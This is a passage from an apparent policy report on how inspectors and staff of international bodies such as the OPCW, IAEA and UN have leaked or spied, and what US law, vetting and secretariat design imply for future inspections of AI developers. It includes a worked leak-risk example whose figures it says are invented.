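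The investigators found that Henderson, who wrote the assessment, had contacted engineering companies without permission and kept seeking outside help after the mission's leader told him to stop. He enlisted university professors, wrongly told them that the OPCW had officially hired them, and gave them a USB drive containing Highly Protected documents and images, though he said everything on it was public. He exchanged drafts with the professors through a personal Gmail account and showed his assessment to at least seven colleagues who did not need to see it.

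He eventually got written permission to work with a university, but the investigators found that he did so by misleading a senior official who did not know about the earlier instruction. According to Henderson, that official was the head of the OPCW's inspectorate.

Whelan had left the organisation in August 2018, but the investigators found that he continued to discuss Highly Protected information about Douma with its staff, some of whom had no need to know it. He also wrote to the Director-General to challenge the final report, and tried to persuade staff to support his campaign as late as August 2019.

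Both men refused to cooperate with the inquiry. The OPCW called their breaches deliberate, premeditated and serious, but found insufficient evidence that either had passed the assessment to the website. Henderson told officials he was surprised to see it published, but happy that his information was finally public.

Director-General Fernando Arias told member states that the two men were not whistleblowers but individuals "who could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence". In 2020 the OPCW censured Whelan and another former employee, according to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's ruling proves them right* (2026). The other was presumably Henderson. A written censure is the mildest of the three penalties available against former staff. No published account suggests that the Director-General waived either man's immunity.

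### How the inspectors and their defenders reply

Henderson also rejected the word "whistleblower". In a video for a meeting of UN Security Council members in January 2020, he described himself as a former specialist with concerns and praised the professionalism of the OPCW's staff. He said the team sent to Douma had doubted whether a chemical attack took place, and that the final report was a "complete turnaround" without a clear explanation of what new evidence had caused it. The OPCW responds that it did most of its analysis in the last seven months of the investigation, when neither man was involved.

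Syria asked why the OPCW had investigated the leak but not the claims in the leaked documents. In its reply, published with the Syrian Mission to the OPCW's *Note Verbal* (2020), the secretariat said the inquiry was meant to find out whether staff had broken their duty of secrecy, not to assess what the documents claimed. That scope is reasonable for a disciplinary case, but it could not satisfy people who thought the organisation was using secrecy to hide a mistake.

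Syria also asked why it was a breach for Henderson to consult professors when the mission itself had hired three outside experts. The secretariat replied that it had authorised those experts and put safeguards in place, whereas Henderson had acted without permission and used unprotected email. It did not directly answer Syria's question about whether, if neither man had passed on the document, the person who had was still working there.

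Russia also took up the inspectors' case. In an account that the United Nations (2020) circulated, Russia said the secretariat had suppressed information and kept most of the experts who visited Douma from drafting the final report. Russia also said that José Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General, had signed a letter calling for action to restore trust in the organisation.

Whelan challenged his censure before the International Labour Organisation's Administrative Tribunal, which hears complaints from staff of many international bodies. Whelan (2026) wrote in May that the tribunal had ordered the OPCW to reverse the sanction and pay him damages, though he did not consider the ruling an absolute win. Transcend's *‘Highly Protected’*, an article that defends him and Henderson, claims that the OPCW admitted during the case that it had concealed advice from German experts.

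Whelan's victory at the employment tribunal weakens the secrecy rules as a deterrent, because after six years of litigation the OPCW had to withdraw one of the few penalties it is publicly known to have imposed for breaking them. The ruling does not necessarily mean that he kept the rules, since a tribunal can overturn a penalty because the employer followed an unfair procedure. Nor does it settle what happened in Douma, because an employment tribunal considers how an organisation treated its staff. Al-Bab confirms the order to pay compensation but rejects the idea that the ruling shows the attack was staged.

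### Leaks by conviction and leaks by spies

Henderson and Whelan seem to have acted out of conviction, and the inquiry did not accuse either of working for a government or taking money. People who believe their organisation has misled the world are unlikely to be deterred by a letter of censure, and may see it as proof that they are right.

The OPCW responded with more training, a yearly declaration by staff that they understand the secrecy rules, and a review of its policy against those of six other international organisations. Training helps careless staff, but it would have done less here because the inquiry found that both men had signed secrecy agreements and deliberately broken the rules.

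People who leak out of conviction usually want others to know, so the leak becomes public and the organisation can investigate and warn whoever might suffer. A spy tries to keep the disclosure secret, so the inspected state may continue to rely on defences that a rival already understands. In the Douma case, investigators knew which document had leaked, who wrote it and roughly when, yet after seven months they could not establish how it reached the website. They would have had much less to go on if someone had described a plant to an intelligence officer.

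The distinction is less clear once a government uses the material, because an inspector who wants only to correct the record can still help a state that has its own reasons for attacking the report. Al-Bab points out that a Russian letter to the OPCW dated 26 April 2019 closely resembled parts of the assessment, which appeared online more than two weeks later. Russia may have received an early copy, although the similarities do not prove this or show who supplied it.

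Governments can also break the rules, and the OPCW has been less willing to confront a powerful member than to punish former employees. Al-Bab reports that Russia secretly obtained a confidential report by a Swiss laboratory on samples from the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England, and that Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov quoted it at a news conference. Apparently in response, Arias told the Executive Council that arguing publicly with member states was not in the organisation's interest. Russian agents also tried to hack into the OPCW's network in 2018.

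Secrecy rules normally protect the inspected state, but this leak helped the inspected state, Syria, which criticised the inquiry and promoted the leaked findings. Most of the information the OPCW was protecting concerned its own investigation. An AI inspectorate would also have internal disagreements, for example over whether a developer's defences were good enough. An inspector who lost that argument might publish his evidence to warn the public, and so show thieves how to get in.

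To reduce that risk, an inspectorate could let dissenting staff take their evidence to a small independent panel cleared to read it. The panel would need to examine the substance of the complaint, which the OPCW's inquiry did not do. This might satisfy some inspectors who would otherwise go to the press, but it would not stop a spy, and a few more people would know the secrets.

### Industrial secrets

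It is unclear whether an OPCW inspector has ever leaked a company's industrial secrets. The OPCW, Syria and Al-Bab do not mention such a case in their accounts of the Douma affair, though an earlier leak would have been an obvious comparison.

The lack of a well-known case is only weak evidence that the OPCW's rules have kept industrial secrets safe. The Director-General must report to member states every year on breaches and suspected breaches by staff, so a known case should appear in those reports. But the reports must not reveal the confidential information involved, and a company that lost a trade secret would have good reason to keep quiet. A competitor that received a process diagram from an inspector would be even less likely to mention it.

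## How United States law restricts international inspectors

The United States has most of the leading AI developers, and it already admits inspectors from the IAEA and the OPCW. To guard against spying, Congress has barred inspectors of some nationalities, required federal officials to accompany inspectors, and provided for lawsuits and sanctions if an inspector leaks information. Congress would probably demand similar restrictions under an AI agreement with an international secretariat, because it would almost certainly have to pass a law to carry out the agreement.

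### Nuclear inspections

In December 2006 Congress passed the law that puts the IAEA's Additional Protocol into effect in the United States. Under one section, 22 USC 8162, nationals of any country that the Secretary of State has designated as a supporter of international terrorism may not enter the United States to carry out IAEA inspections. Government personnel must stay with the inspectors at all times during inspections under the protocol. The President must also conduct "vulnerability, counterintelligence, and related assessments" of the sites at least every five years.

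The nationality bar is automatic. Nobody has to show that a particular Iranian inspector is dangerous, and the section does not let the President exempt one who is plainly harmless.

An assessment every five years may be enough for a uranium plant, whose layout changes slowly. An AI developer could rebuild its network several times in that period, so an AI law would need to require assessments much more often.

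The first security review comes before the IAEA learns that a site is on the American list. At least 60 days before declaring sites to the IAEA, the President must send the list to Congress and certify that every agency with a national-security interest in a site has examined it. He must also certify that an inspection there will not compromise information of direct national security significance. When an inspection needs a warrant, the U.S. Code requires the warrant to name each member of the IAEA team, which would make a last-minute substitution difficult.

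A review of this kind would suit AI developers. If the government found the weaknesses first and the developer fixed them, the inspectors could steal less. But the United States chooses which nuclear sites it opens to the IAEA, so it can leave out a site that fails the review. An AI agreement could not allow such exclusions, because a rival most needs to know about the badly guarded developers.

### The Senate's conditions of 1997

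Congress had worked out many of these ideas nine years earlier, when the Senate considered the Chemical Weapons Convention. Jesse Helms, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, submitted a resolution to approve the treaty on 33 conditions. The Congressional Record prints it in full as *Senate Executive Resolution 75* (1997). The Clinton administration accepted 28 conditions and opposed five. The Senate approved the treaty 74 to 26 with 28 conditions attached, as Clinton reported the next day in *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997).

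Condition 18 required the President to certify that no chemical sample collected in the United States would go to a laboratory abroad. Inspectors take samples to look for banned chemicals, but a laboratory could also use a sample to work out how a company makes a legal product. Clinton gave the certification, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 105-77*.

This rule protects a company against everyone at the inspectorate's headquarters, whatever their nationality, because samples stay in the United States. A similar rule for AI would prevent inspectors from taking home copies of log files, disks or network records. But other governments would then have to trust an analysis done in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* reports supporters' concern that the rule undermines confidence in verification and gives other countries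 an excuse to do the same. Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* accused Congress of trying to weaken a treaty that the United States had spent two decades creating.

Another Senate condition limits the intelligence that the United States may give the OPCW to help it find cheating. Before sharing any, American officials normally have to remove whatever could reveal its source and decide that a leak would do "no more than minimal damage" to national security.

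The Senate also used American money to influence the OPCW's headquarters, which it could not regulate directly. The United States paid its full contribution for the first year, but after that the Senate would withhold half until the organisation had an independent oversight office with a duty to check every year that staff stored confidential information securely.

Condition 16 puts similar pressure on the Director-General to waive an employee's immunity. If there is persuasive information that an OPCW employee deliberately leaked an American company's secrets and caused a financial loss, the President must notify Congress within 30 days. If the Director-General has not waived immunity within another 270 days, the United States withholds half of its yearly contribution until he does so or the company is satisfied. An AI secretariat that depended on American funding would find such a threat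 hard to ignore, even if it thought the accused inspector was innocent.

### The argument over industrial espionage

Condition 31, one of the five that the administration opposed, would have gone further than the later nuclear law. It would have required the President to reject every inspector from a country that was on the terrorism list or that he had found, within the past five years, to have violated American nonproliferation law.

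Senator Rod Grams of Minnesota supported it. According to the Congressional Record (1997), he thought the United States was right to suspect that inspectors from states like Iran "would be intent on gaining access to classified or confidential business information".

An opponent of the condition replied that inspectors would learn few trade secrets, because companies could cover equipment, remove papers, and limit how many inspectors entered an area and how long they stayed. He or she added that the United States could already refuse individual inspectors, much as a defence lawyer can reject a juror. The opponent called the condition a "meat ax approach" that would lead other countries to reject all American inspectors in advance, and said it would not keep out a known spy from a country on neither list (Congressional Record, 1997).

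The same speech suggests why the treaty's supporters cared so much about having American inspectors. It quotes Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, a member of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, as saying that inspections would provide information to compare with "what we get through the intelligence community". Zumwalt was talking about catching violators, which is what inspections are for. But an Iranian official could fairly have asked why Iran's inspectors were suspect if the United States expected its own intelligence agencies to benefit from inspections.

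The opponents of condition 31 proposed that the President instead tell the congressional intelligence committees the nationality of every inspector he approved, along with anything damaging that American agencies knew about that person. The treaty's critics refused to consider the proposal. It would have been a better defence against espionage than a list of countries because it relied on evidence about each inspector.

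According to Senate supporters of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the chemical industry's case for the treaty was largely about trade. Senator Paul Wellstone said chemical manufacturers stood to lose as much as $600 million in sales if the United States stayed out (Congressional Record, 1997). American companies would immediately have needed extra certificates to export certain chemicals, and after three years they would have faced a ban on trade in some of them.

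This implies that joining was worth some risk to trade secrets, but not that the risk of espionage was small. AI developers might decide differently. A developer would lose no sales by refusing inspectors unless an agreement restricted trade with countries that stayed out, for example in advanced chips. A leak could also cost the developer far more than one chemical process is worth to a large manufacturer.

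The OPCW's record on industrial secrets since 1997 is too unclear to prove either side right. The warning about retaliation has not been well tested either, because the Senate approved the treaty without condition 31. Congress imposed half of that condition on the IAEA in 2006, but Iran had its own reasons for refusing American inspectors, so its refusal is not good evidence that the law led to retaliation.

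### The 1998 act

In October 1998, Congress passed the law that carries out the chemical weapons treaty. According to the U.S. Code, an FBI agent must accompany each inspection team, except at plants that destroy chemical weapons. Employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the federal workplace-safety agency cannot accompany the teams, presumably because companies did not want a treaty inspection to become an ordinary regulatory one. AI developers may well want the same assurance about agencies that could fine them.

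The act tells the President what to consider when deciding whether to use the treaty's right to refuse an inspector. He must give "great weight" to a reasonable belief that the inspector has been involved in terrorism, has done something that would be a serious crime under American law, or would pose a risk to the "national security or economic well-being of the United States". Because economic harm counts, he could reject a chemist who seemed likely to help a foreign competitor, even if no military secret was at stake. No court can review his decision. The act's rules on choosing inspectors do not bar any nationality.

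The U.S. Code also lets the President deny a request to inspect any facility if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security interests. An inspection of a frontier developer's defences would nearly always meet that test. If an AI law contained the same exception, China would presumably want one too, and each government could then keep inspectors away from any developer it chose.

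Companies also have some protection. For many plants, the government and the OPCW draw up a facility agreement that lists the areas, computers, records and data that inspectors may and may not examine. The owner may help prepare for the negotiations and, where practicable, observe them. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government needs a warrant from a judge. For a challenge inspection, it needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause, which could be hard to get when the evidence is secret intelligence.

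The act also lets a company sue the United States government if an inspector divulges or takes its secrets, since the OPCW accepts no liability. According to the U.S. Code, the company must give a year's notice, during which the government seeks redress through diplomacy. In court, the company has to present enough evidence to make its claim plausible, and the government must then disprove it. The court considers, among other things, whether the technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. That might help a chemical company whose competitor begins making the same product, but it would help an AI developer less, because whoever stole its model weights could use them in private.

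The government can then try to recover the money, including by suing the inspector's home state if the inspector acted on that state's orders and the state refuses to pay. The inspector, and any foreign company that knowingly helped, face sanctions for at least ten years. A government that knowingly encouraged the leak faces at least five years of sanctions, including a ban on buying American weapons and commercial satellites, although the President can waive these for national security reasons. Such sanctions would do little to deter China or Russia, since the United States already does not sell them weapons.

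### A Chinese or Russian inspector

The bar in 22 USC 8162 applies only to inspectors from countries on the terrorism list, which has included Iran, North Korea and Syria but not China or Russia. If the IAEA proposed to send a Chinese or Russian citizen to inspect an American site, the United States would have to use its right to refuse that person individually to keep them out.

If she worked for the OPCW, the 1998 act would not exclude her automatically either. The President could object that she posed a risk to national security or the economy, and he would not have to prove it. He could probably refuse every Chinese inspector on the list this way, one at a time. But China could see that each refusal was a political choice, and could respond by refusing American inspectors. If a statute barred Chinese inspectors, he could say that he had no choice.

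Condition 31 might have covered Chinese inspectors. It would have applied to China, the most important rival in AI, if the President had found within the previous five years that China had violated American nonproliferation law. The Senate considered the condition but approved the treaty without it. The bar that Congress later adopted for IAEA inspectors mostly covers countries with no frontier AI developers.

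If the United States did admit her, officials would accompany her, but they could not control what she remembered.

A Swiss inspector secretly working for China would be harder to stop. Nationality rules would not exclude him, so the government would have to rely on what its intelligence agencies knew about him. Even if a court later found the United States liable for his leak, the act's special provision for suing a foreign state in an American court would not cover China, because it applies only when a state directs one of its own nationals. The President could still impose sanctions on China if he had persuasive information that it had encouraged the leak.

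### Headquarters and later careers

These laws mostly protect sites in the United States. They do not let the American government choose or vet the staff of the IAEA in Vienna or the OPCW in The Hague, so an Iranian barred from American sites could still read the results at the IAEA. The ban on sending samples abroad does limit what reaches the OPCW's headquarters, and the threat to withhold money may encourage better security there.

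The escort rules do not apply to American companies' sites abroad either. If an American developer stored a copy of its model weights in a foreign data centre, the host country would decide which inspectors to admit and who should accompany them. An AI agreement would need to settle whether the developer's home government had any say.

The 1998 act can penalize inspectors even after they leave the OPCW, but only for a leak that has already happened. The United States must refuse a visa to a present or former OPCW employee who deliberately leaked an American company's secrets, provided that the leak caused financial losses and a court has found the United States liable for it. The ban also covers the employee's spouse and minor children. The act does not stop a former inspector from joining a foreign competitor or an intelligence service. A former inspector who passes on what he remembers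 can still visit the United States if nobody traces the leak to him.

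## Intelligence services inside international secretariats

An inspectorate's headquarters collects reports from many countries, so a foreign intelligence service may gain more from one agent there than from one on an inspection team. Soviet and Russian services have put officers on the staff of international organisations, sent an officer to an international court under a false name, and tried to break into a headquarters network from outside. An inspector who is not a spy can also pass information to his own government.

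### Officials who answered to Moscow

In the mid-1980s, about 800 Soviet citizens worked for the United Nations and its agencies. UN staff swear not to take instructions from any government. Arkady Shevchenko, the most senior Soviet official at the UN until he defected in 1978, wrote that every Soviet citizen who took this oath had to commit perjury, according to the New York Times' *Spying at the U.N.* (1985).

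The most detailed public description of the Soviet system is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Soviet Presence in the U.N. Secretariat* (1985), which American intelligence agencies wrote for the committee. Moscow nominated Soviet citizens for UN jobs instead of having them apply, and lent them to the UN on short contracts. The KGB invented work histories for its own candidates. It also staffed and controlled the UN's information office in Moscow, which handled the paperwork.

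New Soviet officials reported to their country's mission, its embassy to the UN, before starting work. The mission instructed them, reviewed their UN work and appraised their performance. They also had to hand over their entire UN salaries to a clerk at the mission, who paid them what a Soviet diplomat of the same rank earned plus 10 per cent. The agencies estimated that Moscow made about $20 million a year this way. The practice began in the early 1960s, after the Soviet ambassador to Austria complained that young graduates at international organisations earned three times his salary and were buying Western cars.

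Soviet staff in the UN's personnel offices could read their colleagues' files to look for people with money troubles or grievances. They helped agents of other nationalities get UN jobs, and they could block the promotion of colleagues who would not cooperate. A state that refused every Soviet inspector would therefore not have kept out everyone who worked for the Soviet Union.

Some intelligence officers used their UN jobs mainly to spy on the host country. Anatoliy Andreyev, a UN librarian, met a civilian employee of the American military at a librarians' conference on Long Island in 1973. They exchanged unclassified documents for a year before Andreyev offered money for classified ones. UN staff could travel more freely than Soviet diplomats, and their UN identification did not show their nationality. Foreign intelligence officers would have a similar reason to work at an AI inspectorate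 headquartered near frontier developers, even if they never saw an inspection report.

The agencies counted 69 Soviet citizens at the IAEA in 1984. They wrote that since the late 1950s, Soviet officials there had used jobs in libraries and research offices to get legitimate access to Western equipment, software and databases. They did not describe any Soviet inspector stealing a plant's secrets.

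### How many were spies

The agencies estimated that about a quarter of the Soviets in the UN Secretariat were intelligence officers. They did not explain how they reached that figure, and they were also responsible for watching the Soviets there.

It is also unclear which group the estimate covers. The text refers to 800 Soviets throughout the UN system, but the table adds up to 773. Of these, 469 worked for the UN and the rest for bodies such as the IAEA and UNESCO. A quarter of 469 is about 117, but Senator William Roth announced that 200 of the 800 were spies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *200 Soviets on U.N. Staff Are Spies, Report to Say* (1985). He was promoting a bill to restrict their travel at the time.

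The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, cited a higher FBI estimate that about 30 per cent of Soviet UN employees were KGB officers. In *Soviet Espionage at the United Nations*, it later used the Senate committee's figure to argue for tighter restrictions. These numbers probably all come from American counterintelligence, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

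The exact share may matter less for an inspectorate than the agencies' claim that every Soviet employee had to help the KGB when it asked. If so, even an honest Soviet engineer with no intelligence training could have had to describe a plant he had visited. Not everyone was eager to help. Soviet employees had to report every contact with a foreigner, and the agencies noted that they avoided meeting Western friends in the UN's coffee shops so they wouldn't have to write the report.

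The Soviet system depended on Moscow's unusual control over its citizens' jobs, pay and careers. Another government could copy parts of that system if it chose the candidates for an inspectorate and decided what happened to them when they came home.

### A Russian officer with a Brazilian identity

In April 2022 a man travelling as Viktor Muller Ferreira, a 33-year-old Brazilian, arrived in the Netherlands to start an internship at the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes. The Dutch security service identified him as Sergey Cherkasov, an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. According to the service's statement (AIVD, 2022), the Netherlands refused him entry and sent him back to Brazil on the first flight.

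The International Criminal Court had already accepted him as an intern (DutchNews.nl, 2022). The internship would have given him access to the court's building and computer systems while it was investigating alleged Russian crimes in Ukraine, according to *Russian spy 'tried to penetrate International Criminal Court'*. He could also have looked for people to recruit and perhaps influenced criminal proceedings, according to a summary by cyberwar.nl.

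Officers like Cherkasov, called "illegals", live abroad under foreign identities and hide all ties to their own country. In *Cover identity of Russian intelligence officer* (2022), the Dutch intelligence service AIVD published a document setting out his invented life story. The document dates from around 2010, according to infonews.ca, so the GRU had probably been preparing him for more than ten years.

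A rule against Russian staff would not have stopped him. If an inspectorate had proposed him to an inspected state, the state would have seen a Brazilian name and nationality and plausible qualifications, and would have had little reason to object unless its intelligence service already knew something about him.

A foreign service would find it harder to place a spy with an invented career as a senior AI inspector than as an intern. A security engineer usually has former colleagues who can describe their work, and in a small field a few telephone calls might expose a false career. But an inspectorate also needs interns, translators and computer technicians, some of whom could reach the files. The service could also recruit a real engineer.

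### The Russian team outside the OPCW

In 2018 Dutch authorities caught a team of GRU officers near the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. A parked car held their equipment for breaking into the organisation's wireless network. According to infonews.ca's report on Cherkasov, the Dutch defence minister accused the GRU of targeting both the OPCW and the international investigation into the downing of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine.

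This kind of attack does not require a disloyal employee, so careful hiring cannot prevent it. An inspectorate can reduce the damage by keeping sensitive files off its network, or by leaving them at the inspected site as the IAEA sometimes does. It can also choose a host country with a capable counterintelligence service. In the Cherkasov and OPCW cases, the Netherlands protected an international organisation that probably could not have identified the Russian officers itself.

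A host government that protects a headquarters by watching for foreign spies will also learn a good deal about the people who work there. If the host were the United States or China, the other country would probably see that as a threat in itself.

### An inspector who told his own government

On 7 June 1981 Israel bombed a nuclear reactor near Baghdad, arguing that Iraq meant to use it to make nuclear weapons. Roger Richter, an American inspector at the IAEA, resigned nine days later and testified to the US Senate that the Agency's inspections could not have detected a weapons programme of that kind.

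Richter had already written a report on the reactor for the US mission to the IAEA in 1980. According to JTA's *Cranston Presents IAEA Documents*, he concluded that the available information pointed to an "aggressive" Iraqi effort to develop a nuclear weapons capability within five years. According to JTA's *Likelihood Emerges State Dept. May Never Report on Review of U.S. Arms*, the State Department confirmed that it had received the report and officials had read it.

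Nothing in the public record suggests that American intelligence recruited Richter. He seems to have been worried about Iraq and thought his own government should know. The IAEA's secrecy rule makes no exception for good motives, but it is unclear how seriously he broke it. He described the report as his personal views "and some information I had provided", and he did not want to give the Senate the whole document.

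Richter was the only American inspector in the International Atomic Energy Agency section that covered Iraq, but he had never inspected anything there. According to his testimony in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Israeli Air Strike* (1981), Soviet and Hungarian inspectors had carried out every inspection in Iraq since 1976, because Iraq could veto other inspectors. Despite the veto, Richter learned enough in Vienna to write to his government. He could describe which facilities Iraq had left out of the design information it gave the Agency, and how often inspectors would visit.

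At the hearing, the committee's chairman, Charles Percy, read the Agency's secrecy clause aloud to Richter. The senators then argued mostly about whether the State Department had classified his report. Senator Alan Cranston, who supported Richter, objected that the American government had no right to classify a document produced at an international agency. Senator John Glenn warned that anyone who disagreed with a policy could then release secrets and call it an act of conscience. In the end, Richter paraphrased the disputed passage.

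Cranston had also obtained internal IAEA documents from what he called American sources at the Agency, and he gave them to reporters. He said they were not classified, but American classification would not have settled whether the Agency's staff were free to pass them on.

The Agency's Director General, Sigvard Eklund, defended its inspections, saying that inspectors or French technicians at the reactor would have detected secret activity "with very high probability", according to Time's *Could Iraq Have Cheated*. Gruemm, the head of its safeguards department, dismissed Richter in *Safeguards and Tamuz* as "a former inspector who actually was never in Iraq". Iraq had received only about 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, less than half of the 25 kilograms that the Agency regarded as enough for a bomb. Gruemm added that the Agency had planned to inspect every two weeks once Iraq had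 that much, and that making large amounts of plutonium would have required visible changes to the reactor.

Gruemm did not accuse Richter of breaking the secrecy rules or mention any penalty. Richter had already resigned, so the Agency could no longer dismiss him. Gruemm also published more about Iraq than the Agency normally would, explaining that he could go beyond its "very tight rules" because so many details were already public. He described the amount of fuel, the dates of inspections and the methods the Agency had planned to use. After one person discloses a secret, an inspectorate may have to disclose others to defend itself.

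An AI inspector could end up in Richter's position. If an American inspector believed that thieves could easily copy a dangerous model from a Chinese developer, he might warn Washington before his organisation had decided what to do. Even if his motives were good, he would have revealed the weakness to China's main rival.

The hearing record includes an unsigned reply to Richter, apparently written by American officials. They argued that the IAEA's inspectors came from enough different countries to make collusion with an inspected state extremely unlikely. This is a real advantage of mixed teams, but each added nationality also gives another government an inspector who may feel, as Richter did, that his country ought to know what he has learned.

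### Putting inspectors on the UN payroll

In December 1999 the UN Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) to make its weapons inspectors in Iraq more independent. UNSCOM had relied on inspectors lent and paid by governments, and the United States had reportedly infiltrated it. UNMOVIC employed its inspectors as UN staff and paid them from the UN's share of Iraqi oil revenue.

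UNMOVIC employed its inspectors directly, which removed some of the leverage governments have over seconded staff. A government could no longer stop an inspector's salary, and an inspector no longer had an employer at home who expected a report. UNMOVIC could also dismiss an inspector for misconduct without asking a government to take him back.

Paying inspectors a UN salary could not change where they had trained or where they would work next. Scott Ritter told the Yale Oral History programme that he had just left active service as a Marine intelligence officer when he joined UNSCOM in September 1991. His background does not show that he misused his position, but a rule about who pays inspectors would not exclude someone with the same background.

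The earlier cases also show that a payroll rule can do little alone. The UN paid the Soviet officials of the 1980s, but their mission took the money and set their real pay. The IAEA paid Richter, who gave up a newly extended five-year contract to testify. Cherkasov would have concealed his real employer whatever the court paid him.

UNMOVIC's record is not enough to judge how well the reform worked. Its inspectors were in Iraq for less than four months, from November 2002 until just before the American-led invasion in March 2003. That left little time for a leak to happen and be discovered, and a successful spy would have tried to hide it.

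### Whose files would a secretariat use?

A national security service vets its country's citizens by checking police, financial and intelligence records, interviewing people who know them, and repeating the process every few years. A secretariat can check degrees and call former employers, but it would need a government's help with the rest.

A candidate's own government knows the most about them, but it may also have recruited them as a spy. The Soviet KGB both carried out the background checks and wrote the false biographies. A clean report from such a government would be worthless, and an unfavourable one might only mean that the candidate had criticised it.

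The host government could check candidates instead. The Dutch knew something about Cherkasov that the ICC apparently did not. But a host with a say over every appointment could reject people for political reasons or approve its own agents. Other members would have to take its word, because it would rarely want to reveal the sources behind a warning.

National intelligence services keep the kind of files that a secretariat would need to vet its staff. The CIA's *Soviets in the UN System* (1984) includes a directory of Soviet and East European staff. But the UN could hardly have let the CIA use that directory to decide whom the UN should hire, and the Soviet Union would have demanded the same right for the KGB.

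An AI inspectorate could use this rivalry to screen candidates by sending every name to both the United States and China and asking only whether they object. Each would have a strong reason to look for the other's agents. But neither would report its own, and both might miss an agent of a third country. A service that recognised a spy might also stay silent to protect its source or to watch the spy. Both governments could also use their objections to remove the most capable candidates, so the inspectorate would face the same problem as the IAEA with Iran.

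If a secretariat kept its own vetting files, it would create another target for intelligence services, because the files would have to record debts, relatives abroad and past contacts with foreign officials. Soviet staff looked for recruits in the UN's ordinary personnel records, and vetting files would have been more useful to them.

Vetting before appointment also cannot detect someone whom a foreign service recruits later. People from many countries meet at international headquarters every day, so an official can meet a foreign intelligence officer there without attracting attention. Norwegian prosecutors accused Arne Treholt, a member of Norway's delegation to the UN from 1980 to 1982, of passing secrets to a KGB officer whom he met in the UN library. Treholt was a diplomat, not a UN employee, but UN staff used the same building.

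### A worked example with invented figures

A secretariat cannot be sure that none of its staff work for an intelligence service, so the comparison between neutral and rival inspectors depends on how likely a leak is. The figures below are invented because nobody has published the data needed to estimate the real ones.

If inspectors from a rival state examine an AI developer's security, they will report what they saw to their government, because that is their job. A foreign government is therefore certain to learn of the developer's weaknesses.

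Now suppose that the eight work for an international secretariat, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of secretly serving some state. Another 40 people at headquarters read the report, and each of them has a 1 per cent chance. If p is the chance for each of n inspectors, and q is the chance for each of m readers, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ × (1 − q)ᵐ

The eight inspectors alone pose a 34 per cent risk (1 − 0.95⁸). The 40 readers alone pose almost the same risk, 33 per cent (1 − 0.99⁴⁰), although the individual risk is only 1 per cent for each reader, compared with 5 per cent for each inspector. The combined risk is 56 per cent. It falls back to 34 per cent if the report stays at the developer's site and nobody at headquarters reads it.

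Better vetting helps more in this example. If it cut each inspector's chance to 1 per cent and each reader's to 0.2 per cent, the total would be 15 per cent even with the report at headquarters.

A secret leak gives the developer no warning, so it may do more harm than a rival's open inspection. The last column shows how many times more harmful a leak would have to be before the neutral inspectorate lost its advantage.

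| Who inspects, and where the report goes | Chance that a government learns of the weaknesses | Break-even harm of a secret leak |
|---|---|---|
| Rival state | 100% | Not applicable |
| Secretariat, report at headquarters | 56% | 1.8 times |
| Secretariat, report kept on site | 34% | 3 times |
| Secretariat with better vetting, report at headquarters | 15% | 6.7 times |
| Secretariat with better vetting, report kept on site | 8% | 13 times |

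One nationality could account for most of the risk, even if 5 per cent is high for an ordinary inspector. If one of the eight came from a state that placed intelligence officers at the rate the American agencies claimed for the Soviet Union, the chance that he was an officer would be 25 per cent. With only a 2 per cent chance for each of the other seven, the chance of at least one officer on the team would still be 35 per cent.

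The calculation assumes that one inspector's disloyalty makes another's no more or less likely. This would be wrong if a single government had chosen several of the inspectors. In the extreme case, where either all eight inspectors are loyal or all eight are disloyal, the chance of a leak from the team is only 5 per cent, but the agents could cover for one another and control what the inspectorate reported. If a foreign service never placed more than one agent on a team, the same individual risk of 5 per cent would give a 40 per cent chance of a leak.

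The assumption of independence could also fail because intelligence services respond to what they find. If a service wanted the reports badly enough, it would keep approaching people until somebody agreed, so a fixed figure would understate the chance of a leak. Replacing staff also adds to the risk. If 48 new people, each as likely to leak as the person they replaced, took over and read the old reports, the total would rise from 56 to 80 per cent. The example leaves out hackers too. A 10 per cent chance that they copied the report from headquarters would raise the total from 56 to 60 per cent.

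In the table, a leak to any government also counts as equally harmful, but a developer in the United States would worry much more about China than about a country that could not run a stolen model. If a quarter of the risk under neutral inspection came from agents of the main rival, the chance that at least one of them leaked would be about 18 per cent, compared with certainty under rival inspection. Neutral inspection would give the developer a good deal of protection from its main rival, but would expose it to other governments that would have had no agents on a rival's team.

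Some of those governments might pass the information to the rival or sell it. The rival's own officials might also leak what their inspectors reported, a risk the example leaves out. The harm would also depend on what the leaker had seen and when.

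## Who would inspect under the draft AI agreements

By late November 2026, no agreement between governments gave a foreign state or an international body the right to inspect an AI developer. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a model sold in Europe, but it does not station inspectors inside American companies. Outsiders who work inside a developer are there at its invitation. Researchers have proposed stronger arrangements, and one draft treaty would send American and Chinese officials into each other's data centres.

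### What the United States and China have agreed

In 2024 an American delegation went to Switzerland to discuss the dangers of AI with Chinese officials. Four attendees said the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an academic worry and moved the discussion to American export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. That November the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons but did not provide for inspections.

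In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

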